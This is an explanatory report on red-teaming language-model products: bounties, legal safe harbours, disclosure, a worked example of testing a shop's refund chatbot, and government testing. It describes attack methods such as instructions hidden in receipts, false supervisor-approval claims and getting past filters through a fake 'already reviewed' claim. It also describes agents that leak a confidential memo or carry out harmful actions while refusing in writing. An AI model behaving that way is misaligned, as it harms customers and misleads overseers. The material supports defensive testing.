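Microsoft's Zero Day Quest combines a bounty with a contest and covers Copilot, the Azure cloud service, Microsoft 365 and several other products. For the 2026 event, the company ran an open research challenge from 4 August to 4 October 2025, then planned to invite up to 45 researchers to its headquarters in spring 2026. Researchers could qualify by earning enough in the challenge or by having already received an award for a serious flaw in cloud or AI products. At the event, researchers work alongside Microsoft's engineers, which should make it easier to explain a complicated fault and check the repair.

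SecurityWeek reports that researchers found more than 80 high-impact cloud and AI flaws at an event with a $5 million prize pool, apparently this one. That count doesn't separate language models from ordinary cloud software, and neither do the figures for all of Microsoft's bounties. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Microsoft выплатила $20 млн за уязвимости за год*, counts over 2,500 confirmed reports and gives the largest award as $200,000. The average is therefore at most $8,000 a report. The $20 million is more than forty times what Microsoft's 18 university gifts would total if all of them matched the two whose amounts are known.

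Qualifying participants by their past awards is likely to select experienced security researchers. That makes sense for finding flaws in Azure, but it won't fill the gaps in medicine or language that Microsoft's AI Red Team has described.

OpenAI also brings in outsiders for short periods. On 2 November 2026, it announced plans for another internal security sprint, a concentrated round of testing, with the security company Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI staff, using OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's own systems. They should see far more than a bounty hunter can, and OpenAI can agree the limits of the work with them beforehand. But OpenAI chooses the testers and what they test, and the sprint targets its defences and platforms, so it may do little to find harmful answers from ChatGPT.

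### Account bans and lawsuits

Researchers who test a model without the company's invitation may lose access to it. Most companies forbid users to seek harmful output, but testing a safeguard requires doing so. Anthropic explained that in real use it could watch for people who repeatedly set off its filters, investigate them and repair any weakness they had found. This is a good defence against attackers, but a careful researcher would also set off the filters repeatedly.

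A ban can end a study and may also lock the researcher out of an account they need for other work. The legal risk is harder to estimate. A company could accuse a researcher of breaking its terms of service or, in the United States, of violating laws against computer misuse or bypassing technical protections. The threat alone may discourage a student whose university won't pay for a lawyer.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies voluntarily make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to take legal action over research done in good faith, in the public interest and according to established rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also agree not to close researchers' accounts for that work. Researchers need both because a promise not to sue is of little use if they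 lose access to the model.

The main dispute is over who decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues object that Meta and Anthropic had left this to their own "sole discretion". A researcher whose published results embarrass a company would then depend on that company's judgement. An independent reviewer would protect researchers better, but companies would have to give up some control over who may attack their products.

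Companies have reasons to hesitate. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, and a company watching an attack often can't tell the difference. A researcher who extracts weapon instructions in good faith still has them afterwards. Attacks on live products can also expose other customers. Microsoft therefore forbids testers to enter other people's accounts or to use passwords that aren't their own, even ones that have leaked publicly. It also bans automated tests that generate excessive traffic. These limits seem fair. The search in the October study typically needed no more than 110 queries, and one like it might well fit within them.

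None of these reasons requires a company to keep complete discretion. It could let researchers register in advance, give them separate accounts and limit the most dangerous subjects to researchers it has vetted. OpenAI's private bounty already does some of this for biology. But advance approval lets a company turn away its critics, so such a system can't fully replace a general promise.

Companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty invites kinds of attacks on agents that its 2023 programme would have rejected, and Microsoft publishes detailed rules for testers. But Microsoft still reserves the right to respond to anything on its networks that it considers malicious, so it keeps much of the discretion that Longpre and colleagues criticised. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing technical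 protections, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. Researchers therefore depend largely on the companies' promises.

### One flaw, several developers

In ordinary software, researchers often use coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately, give the developer a deadline to fix it, and then publish. The developer can warn customers, and the deadline makes the report harder to ignore. Many published flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared public list so that people can tell they are discussing the same flaw.

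Reporting an attack to one developer works less well when the attack also succeeds against other companies' models, because users of those models remain exposed. Gal Weizman's BragJack attack, for example, affected five browser products, so a fix by one company could protect only that company's users. The finder may not know which other models are vulnerable and may not have the accounts needed to test them. Publishing the attack warns everyone, but it also reveals the attack to criminals.

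*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broader disclosure programmes at each company with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for sending reports to every developer that a flaw might affect. The shared system seems the most useful addition to existing bounties, since attacks in the agent contest transferred readily between models. It would need strict security, because a collection of working attacks on many companies' models would be a target for theft.

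Companies have gone further with technical flaws. In November, OpenAI (2025) adopted a policy of assigning CVE numbers to technical flaws that outsiders report in its products, if those flaws could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. An injection that steals email through a faulty tool could qualify, but a prompt that makes several companies' chatbots encourage self-harm fits the policy poorly, and separate CVE entries from each company wouldn't show that the cause was the same.

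A deadline for repairs is also harder to set. A company can patch a browser in days, but retraining a model takes longer and may only make the attack succeed less often. When a researcher publishes after 90 days, an attack that worked 60% of the time might still work 5% of the time. The developer could at least report both rates, measured with new variations of the attack, and say which of its other models it had checked. The researcher could then decide how much detail to publish, and other companies would know whether to test their own models before the details came out.

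## A company with one chatbot and no red team

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft can pay people to attack their models full time, but most companies that use a language model can't. A hypothetical online kitchenware shop has 60 employees, three of whom are developers, and no security specialists. Its support chatbot runs on a model rented from a large AI company. The chatbot reads customers' messages, the receipts they upload, their order history and the shop's help pages, and it can issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. In a typical month it handles 5,000 conversations and issues 300 refunds.

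### Listing and ranking the harms

The developers first list what could go wrong, with help from colleagues. Support staff know the stories customers tell to get refunds, and the finance manager knows which losses would hurt. Promptfoo, which makes testing software, also suggests involving legal and marketing staff. It cites Air Canada, which was liable for advice its chatbot gave a customer.

They can check a published list for risks they have forgotten. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten main risks of language models, and prompt injection still comes first in 2026. According to Cyber Security News, practitioners' votes made up about 75% of the ranking and data on real incidents about 25%. The order mostly reflects expert opinion about companies in general, so the shop should rank harms by its own likely losses.

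| Harm | Likely cause | Cases a year | Loss per case | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund that breaks the shop's policy | Dishonest customer | 150 | $60 | $9,000 |
| Leak of another customer's address | Stranger | 0.5 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Refund triggered by text hidden in a receipt | Fraudster | 20 | $200 | $4,000 |
| Wrong advice about returns or warranties | Honest mistake | 40 | $50 | $2,000 |
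| Offensive reply that spreads online | Prankster | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

These averages are guesses, and one bad weekend could push losses far above them. If someone posted a working trick online and 300 people used it to claim $200 each, the shop would lose $60,000. Harms that strangers can easily copy should therefore rank higher than their average loss suggests.

### Attacking by hand

Two employees then each spend a day attacking a copy of the chatbot that has made-up customers and a refund tool that moves no money. One invents stories about missing parcels. The other uploads receipts that contain instructions for the chatbot.

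People who know a shop's refund policy have an advantage when testing its chatbot. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) compared attacks on airline and retail agents that had to follow a company policy. General-purpose methods, such as emotional pleas and well-known jailbreaks, succeeded much less often than attacks designed around the policy.

The testers shouldn't stop at the first refusal. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack on a workplace agent that had access to a confidential memo. The agent at first refused to share the memo's figures. In the fourth round it accepted a fake message of approval from a manager, and in the fifth it posted the figures to the whole group. A dishonest customer could likewise claim that a supervisor had already agreed to a refund.

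The testers also need to try each promising attack several times because the chatbot's answers vary. Jason Ross, a product security specialist at Salesforce, describes this problem in TechTarget Japan's *プロンプトインジェクションはなぜ防げない？* (2026). The testers record the text of each attack, how many times they tried it and how many times it worked.

### Three free tools

Software can continue the attacks overnight. The shop could use any of three well-known free tools, which do rather different jobs.

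NVIDIA's garak sends a model a large library of known attacks and runs detectors on the replies. It is a quick way to compare two models before choosing one. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces it to teams that have never run such a scan. However, garak's standard attacks don't test how the chatbot handles the shop's refund policy.

Microsoft built PyRIT, a toolkit for programmers, for its own red team. The user gives an attacking model a goal, and that model converses with the chatbot while another model judges each reply. The conversation ends when the attack succeeds or reaches a limit. PyRIT suits the shop's refund problem well, but a developer has to write the scripts.

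Promptfoo is probably the easiest place for this company to start. It tests a whole application. The developer describes the chatbot, then chooses which kinds of failure to look for and how to deliver the attacks. The tool can run whenever someone changes the software. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) recommends it for this use and says the free edition allows 10,000 probes a month.

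### What the tools miss

Zhou and colleagues tested PyRIT, Promptfoo and two other tools, Dreadnode and DeepTeam, on 46 scenarios in ten working applications. They checked each result against the application's own records. PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 25.4% of their runs and DeepTeam in 21.0%. No tool succeeded in more than 15 scenarios, and all four together succeeded in 18, so running a second tool would add only a little.

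Two scenarios involved improper refunds, one from an online shop's assistant and the other from an agent that handles cryptocurrency. The tools succeeded once in 24 runs. That doesn't prove refunds are safe, because in the online shop a tool could plant only one hostile text per run, while a real fraudster can upload one receipt after another. Zhou and colleagues warn that a failed attack doesn't show that the agent is secure. Promptfoo failed to obtain the confidential memo in all three runs of the main test, then succeeded in the case study. The settings may have differed, but three failed runs were clearly too few to show that the memo was safe.

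The tools can also score their own results incorrectly. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) scored the same replies with garak's standard detectors and with a language model. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on most replies in six categories. Better judges raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, although the paper measured accuracy mainly against another language model. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found error rates of up to 37% in an older version of garak.

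False alarms are especially expensive when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the share of alarms that are real as

πη / [πη + (1 − π)φ]

where π is the share of attacks that truly succeed, η is the chance that the detector flags a real success, and φ is the chance that it flags a harmless reply. The paper puts η at about 0.9 and φ at about 0.3 for simple detectors that look for certain phrases. If one attack in 200 succeeds, 600 attacks will produce about 182 alarms, of which fewer than three are real. At two minutes each, someone will spend six hours reading them.

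For refunds, the shop can avoid most of this work by checking whether the test system recorded a refund. That check also catches failures that the chatbot's reply may hide. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built with two popular toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused in writing. A detector that used only the written refusal would have counted those attacks as unsuccessful. Wrong advice leaves no such record, so a person who knows the policy still has to read a sample of the replies.

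### What 600 clean tries show

The formula used earlier for GPT-Red's attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that an attack with success rate p will work at least once in n independent tries. At a success rate of 0.5%, that chance is about 5% for ten tries and about 95% for 600. An afternoon of testing by hand will therefore miss most attacks with success rates this low, however good the testers are at spotting a success.

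The same calculation gives an upper bound on the success rate after a run with no successes. For 600 tries, the 95% upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ equals 0.05, which is just under 0.5%. Dividing three by the number of tries gives approximately the same result. The true rate could be zero, but a rate above the bound would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

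A rate of 0.5% may still be too high, because someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also assumes that the tries are independent, which is rarely true. Suppose the 600 tries consist of 30 different attacks, each repeated 20 times, and each attack either always works or never does. The repetitions add no information, so the upper bound on the share of such attacks that work is the one for 30 tries, 9.5%, not 0.5%. Automated attackers tend to find the same fault repeatedly, so the shop should count different methods as well as attempts.

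Even with 600 truly different attacks, the bound applies only to the kinds of attack the shop tried, not to an attacker who rewrites the receipt after each reply.

### Repairing a fault without annoying customers

Suppose the testers get a refund 30% of the time by falsely claiming that a supervisor approved it. The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the chatbot's instructions, but Chen, Liu and colleagues found that such defences help only to a limited extent. A better fix is to have the refund software check the shop's own records for approval and ignore anything the chatbot says about it.

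The attack then becomes a regression test. If the repair had done nothing, the attack would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in nine reruns. An attack that originally worked 5% of the time would need 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In either case, a single clean rerun, which a busy developer will be tempted to accept, would be poor evidence that the repair worked.

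The repair may also make the chatbot refuse honest customers. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They work for Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, but the shop can easily adopt the principle itself. It can write 100 ordinary requests, including some angry and badly spelled ones, and run them alongside the attacks. If the repaired chatbot wrongly refuses 3% of such requests, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

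A repair that prevents 50 improper refunds of $60 saves $3,000 a year. If it also makes the chatbot refuse 3% of the shop's 3,600 legitimate refunds, 108 customers will need help from a person. At $20 each, that help costs $2,160, not counting lost customers.

The shop reruns both sets after any change to the model, the instructions, the documents or the tools. It controls most of these changes, but its supplier may update or withdraw the model. Franco's tests showed that a newer model can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. The shop should therefore stay on a fixed version if the supplier allows it and test the next version before switching.

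Falling prices also encourage companies to switch models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%, when customers seemed much more interested in price. A cheaper model may behave very differently. Oathout and colleagues gave six models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44%, while the two best closed models did so for under 1%. Those requests have little to do with refunds, but the gap shows that one model's test results are a poor guide to how another will behave.

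### How the routine compares with OWASP's manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, divides red-teaming into eight phases. Most of them have a simple equivalent at the shop.

| Phase | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Planning | Lists and ranks the harms, and sets up a safe copy of the chatbot |
| Reconnaissance | Very little, because its own developers built the chatbot |
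| Attack surface mapping | Lists everything the model reads and every tool it can use |
| Exploitation | Attacks by hand, then with software |
| Persistence | Checks whether an attack can affect later conversations |
| Impact assessment | Works out the most each successful attack could cost |
| Reporting | Records the attack, its success rate and who will repair the fault |
| Remediation | Repairs the fault and keeps the attack as a regression test |

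The persistence phase is the most useful addition to the shop's routine. If the chatbot saves notes in a customer's file, text planted in a receipt today could influence a refund next month. A test that starts each conversation with an empty file would miss this.

According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, testers following the July draft would turn successful attacks into regression tests that run automatically when developers change the software. They would also write a rule for detecting each attack in live use. At the shop, such a rule could alert someone when one customer receives several refunds in a week.

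The manual covers far more than this company needs, including attacks on training data and attempts to copy a model. A few pages of notes should be enough for one chatbot. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* may suit a first attempt better because it offers a shorter sequence, from defining the scope to assessing the risks.

### What a year of testing costs

Running the attacks is cheap. Suppose each automated conversation has five rounds, and the chatbot, the attacking model and the judge together read 30,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and write 5,000. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-6 Sol, so each conversation costs 11 cents and 600 cost $66. The same run would cost $3.30 with GPT-6 Luna, $330 with GPT-6 Astra, and $264 at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

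The table adds staff time at $60 an hour. It assumes four rounds of attacks by hand and twelve changes a year. After each change, the company runs 400 conversations, made up of 20 attempts at each of 15 past failures and the 100 ordinary requests. All the conversations use GPT-6 Sol.

| Work | Hours | Staff cost | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing and ranking harms | 6 | $360 | none |
| Attacking by hand | 40 | $2,400 | negligible |
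| Setting up the software | 24 | $1,440 | none |
| 600 automated attacks, with review | 6 | $360 | $66 |
| Repairs and new regression tests | 24 | $1,440 | none |
| Twelve reruns | 48 | $2,880 | $528 |
| Total | 148 | $8,880 | $594 |

The total is about $9,500, and tokens account for 6% of it. Even with GPT-6 Astra, staff time would cost three times as much as the models. Large projects have similar proportions. Chen, Liu and colleagues spent $120,000 on model use to build their test platform and benchmark. The work also took more than 16,000 hours of experts' time, which would cost $960,000 at the shop's rate. Cheaper models therefore won't make testing much cheaper unless they also take over the reviewing and repairs.

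Hiring outsiders costs more. Praetorian (2026), a security company, sells three levels of testing for generative AI, lasting two to four, four to eight and eight to twelve weeks. At an illustrative $200 an hour, one tester working full time for two weeks would cost $16,000, and repeating the test after each of twelve changes a year would cost $192,000. But a professional would probably find faults the shop's staff miss, and Praetorian's reports explain how to reproduce them, so the shop could rerun those attacks itself. OWASP publishes criteria for judging such companies, according to the project page for its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*.

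### AI and security companies are buying the tool makers

Promptfoo, the shop's easiest tool, now belongs to a company that sells language models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the price. Agent Security Index lists deals by two security companies: Zscaler bought SPLX, and CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode. It also lists the purchase of Enkrypt AI by Anaconda, a software company. Kovacs writes that SecurityWeek counted 13 security deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024.

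A tool's owner could make its own models look good. TinyFish, another AI company, notes that Promptfoo already used GPT-5 as its default judge for red-teaming and that OpenAI had announced no formal separation between the free tool and its commercial platform. Neither fact shows that Promptfoo favours OpenAI. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep it open source and to support many companies' models. Its licence also lets anyone copy the code and continue developing it, although volunteers might struggle to keep the attacks up to date.

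The shop can protect itself fairly cheaply by storing its attacks and results in plain files that another tool could read, and by occasionally using a judge from a different supplier. A change in price may be a bigger risk than bias. Of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index compares, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. Its standard paid plans cost $149 and $1,499 a month.

### How many companies test repeatedly

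The best available survey suggests that many companies don't assess the security of AI tools before using them. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations said they had a process for doing so, up from 37% a year earlier. This included 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so only once. Roughly a third had no process.

Even the 40% probably overstates how many companies repeatedly attack their own chatbots, because a review might only be a questionnaire sent to a supplier. Webster and D'Angelo report that Promptfoo has 130,000 active developers a month, but this doesn't show how many use it for repeated attacks. The tool also runs ordinary quality tests, and a developer who uses it once before launch counts the same as one who uses it after every change.

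A lack of skills may be part of the reason. In the same survey, 54% of organisations named insufficient knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for cybersecurity. The question didn't cover testing AI systems, but that work also needs people who understand language models and security.

### More testing or less power

The shop could instead limit what the chatbot can do. The chatbot reads untrusted text, reaches private data and moves money, so under Meta's Rule of Two it shouldn't work unsupervised. If it only collected the details and staff handled every refund, 300 refunds a month at four minutes each would take 240 hours a year and cost $6,000 at $25 an hour.

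Having staff approve the refunds that the chatbot prepares costs less than a quarter as much as the testing programme. At 90 seconds per refund, approval takes 90 hours a year and costs $2,250. It also directly addresses the two refund harms, which make up $13,000 of the $21,000 in expected losses.

In a test by Zhou and colleagues, text in an invoice persuaded a banking assistant to choose the attacker as the payee. The assistant asked the user to confirm the payment, and this approval step stopped the fraud. At the shop, a member of staff has to give the approval, because the person chatting may be the thief rather than the victim. The reviewer should also see the original order record, because a hostile receipt can distort the chatbot's summary.

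People who approve hundreds of refunds will eventually stop looking closely, so the shop needs fixed rules as well. Its software can limit each refund to the original card and the amount the customer paid, and cap automatic refunds at $1,000 a day. Under that cap, the trick that spread over a weekend would cost at most $2,000 instead of $60,000. The software can also let the chatbot open only the signed-in customer's records, which removes the simplest way to leak someone else's address.

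With these limits in place, the shop has less reason to test so heavily. Preventing all three harms unrelated to refunds would save $8,000 a year, less than the full programme costs. A couple of days of manual attacks each year, with an automatic rerun after each change, would be easier to justify. Those tests should focus on wrong advice, leaks and whether the limits work.

Having staff approve every refund makes less sense for a larger company, because the cost of approval grows with the number of refunds while the cost of testing hardly changes. At about 1,300 refunds a month, approving every one would cost as much as the full testing programme, and at 30,000 a month it would cost $225,000 a year. A company that large would do better to keep the fixed rules, test thoroughly and ask staff to approve only large or unusual refunds.

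## Red-teaming as public assurance

The kitchenware shop rents its model from a large AI company and knows only what that company has published about its own red-teaming. Customers and regulators are often in a similar position. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red-teaming is a concrete enough practice to build regulation on. They concluded that it wasn't yet, and warned that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", or measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

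### Six exercises and 104 papers

The Carnegie Mellon University researchers searched reports and news stories for recent exercises and studied six, including DeepMind's automated attacks, Anthropic's work with crowdworkers and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. For each one they asked what the organisers meant by red-teaming, which model and risks they tested, who did the work and what happened to the findings. They also sorted 104 research papers by risk and method, and read public comments sent to the US standards agency, NIST.

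The exercises had little in common. Some had a single round, while others used early results to choose what to test next. In one, testers looked for risks to national security, but most had a vague goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Organisers hoped a vague goal would produce varied attacks, but testers with little time often returned to whatever behaviour was easiest to provoke.

Resources varied by team. Crowdworkers and contestants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the companies described six or seven months of testing before release. None of the six published its full costs, so an outside group couldn't work out what a similar exercise would need.

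Only three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and only Anthropic's crowdworker study published all its attacks. Every exercise found problems, but none led a company to hold back its model. The companies may have fixed the worst faults before release, but they often reported too little about repairs for anyone to tell. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, while outside testers usually have no power to block one.

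Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Fewer than a fifth dealt only with harms that the researchers consider unacceptable in any setting, such as leaking private data. The researchers think disputed harms get too much attention. This criticism seems too harsh, since a harm can be serious even if people disagree about where it begins. But a company that wants to reassure the public about a disputed harm first has to publish the standard it used.

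The review covers only six exercises, a small sample, and only what companies had disclosed by early 2024. Companies have published more since then, but the questions that the researchers wrote for future red teams show that many of the same gaps remain. The table gives a shortened list of these questions.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Before | Which version of the model, with which safeguards? Which risks, and why those? What would count as success? |
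| During | Who is on the team, and what might they overlook? Do their time, computing power and access match a real attacker's? |
| After | What did the exercise cost and find? Who can read the findings? Who will make the repairs, and how will anyone check them? |

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human testers, for example, left several of these questions unanswered.

Feffer and colleagues want every report to state, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the company did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. They present the questions as a starting point and haven't tested whether using them improves exercises.

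### Testing the decisions behind the model

Even a complete report on a model may leave out the decision that caused a problem. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that most AI red teams attack systems that companies have already built, whereas military red teams also challenged a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it. They want red teams to examine seven stages in a system's life. The questions in this table apply those stages to the shop's chatbot.

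| Stage | A question for the shop |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does handling refunds need a language model, or would a web form do? |
| Design | Can text in a receipt affect the refund tool? |
| Data | Who can change the help pages that the chatbot reads? |
| Development | Do any outside software components have known flaws? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, can the shop return to the old version? |
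| Maintenance | Would anyone notice a slow rise in wrong refunds? |
| Retirement | Who deletes the stored conversations when the shop replaces the chatbot? |

Lawyers, managers and support staff could answer several of these questions better than someone who is good at jailbreaks. The wider view would also help with faults like the outdated video component that Microsoft found.

Majumdar and colleagues concede that their proposal would require companies to reorganise how their departments work together, that the necessary tools don't exist yet, and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour varies. They report no trial of the full approach.

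Another drawback of the proposal is that outsiders would find it much harder to check a claim that a company red-teamed its whole development process than a narrow claim, such as that a hostile email got a model to reveal a passport number in 42% of test conversations. A broad exercise will probably find more faults, but its results will be less clear to the public.

### Finding faults without certifying safety

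Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and in all six exercises it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They object to concluding that a model is safe because someone has red-teamed it.

Using red-teaming to reassure the public can also conflict with using it to find faults. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning by Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people may share less about possible weaknesses if they treat it as one. A company that needs a clean result to sell its product has a reason to hire a weak team, give it little time or keep the worst findings out of the report, while a company that only wants to find faults has the opposite incentives.

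Outsiders also can't tell how many exercises a company ran. Suppose a model has a serious fault and any one team has a 20% chance of missing it. If five teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds nothing is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Suppose five teams test a faulty model, and each has a 20% chance of missing the fault. A company that publishes only its best result could often show a clean report. If it had to publish all five, the chance that every report was clean would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if the teams' misses were independent. Real teams tend to miss the same things, so the actual chance would be higher. Even so, the public learns far more from a clean report if it knows the company has no unpublished ones.

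### What the law requires

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition covered harmful output, unexpected behaviour and misuse, but Feffer and colleagues point out that it did not specify who should take part, what resources they needed or how a company should handle the findings. The order required federal agencies to write guidelines and developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

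Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty covers foreign companies that offer such models in the EU, but not a business that merely builds a chatbot on one.

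The Act doesn't specify how often developers must test, although its preamble stresses testing before a model first goes on the market. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 assess a model before release and run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a set amount of extra training. They also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. Under the code, they should generally use independent evaluators as well.

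OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta refused to sign, but it is still bound by the Act and would have to show its compliance in some other way. Signatories send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Most of the assurance therefore goes to the regulator rather than the public.

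The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. As of December 2026, it is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will use these powers.

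### Government testers in 2025

Governments can also attack the models themselves, with the developers' agreement. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new flaws. Under some conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on sites they had logged into.

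CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. Its testers then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the whole sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. The case is good evidence for mixed teams, since the testers needed knowledge of both conventional software flaws and language models to show that the flaws were dangerous.

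In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a longer exercise to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its team, which included specialists in biology and in attacking models, sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters. OpenAI fixed some faults in software, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some filters. The institute then attacked the safeguards again.

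British and American testers also attacked the filters around Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the text. Another attack encoded a harmful conversation so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking that one method. The testers built software that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws they found or how long the repairs took.

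The companies gave these testers far more access than a contestant or bounty hunter usually gets.

| Access | OpenAI, to the UK institute | Anthropic, to both bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Models without safeguards | Versions with some guardrails removed | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal documents | Rules on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known flaws and content rules |
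| View inside the filters | The monitoring models' reasoning | The filters' scores |
| Contact | Roughly weekly meetings | Daily contact at critical times |

OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A real attacker would have none of these advantages. By the end of the exercise, the UK institute could not develop a universal jailbreak without triggering many warnings, and it judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. That judgement covers the whole system, including the monitoring, so it is more useful to the public than a result for the model alone.

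The companies chose to publish these accounts, and the AI Security Institute welcomed them and directed readers to the companies' websites. The companies admit to embarrassing flaws in them, but a company that had fixed nothing would have had little reason to write such an account.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute also publishes its own findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A test that recorded only whether a system could be broken would have given every system the same result.

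The institute therefore also measures how long its experts need to break a system. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took ten minutes to break with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

Other comparisons show how narrow the progress was. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works at the institute, reports that jailbreaking takes about five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones. A company could truthfully advertise the five-hour result even though its customers had much weaker protection against other harmful requests. Davies also says open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute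 also found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

Expert time is a helpful measure because it can be used to estimate what an attack costs. At $200 an hour, seven hours comes to $1,400, which wouldn't stop a well-funded group. But one successful search is a small sample, and another expert might need three hours or fifteen. The figure also goes out of date. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an attack that once took days of skilled work may soon need little of an expert's time.

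### More agreements and less publication in 2026

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under new terms.

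Microsoft also signed an agreement with the UK institute. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* explains that the American work will develop shared methods and data for adversarial testing, while the British work will cover dangerous abilities, safeguards, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft's own red team has studied a similar situation, in which a chatbot talks with a user in distress. Microsoft promises to share what it learns but doesn't commit to publishing test results.

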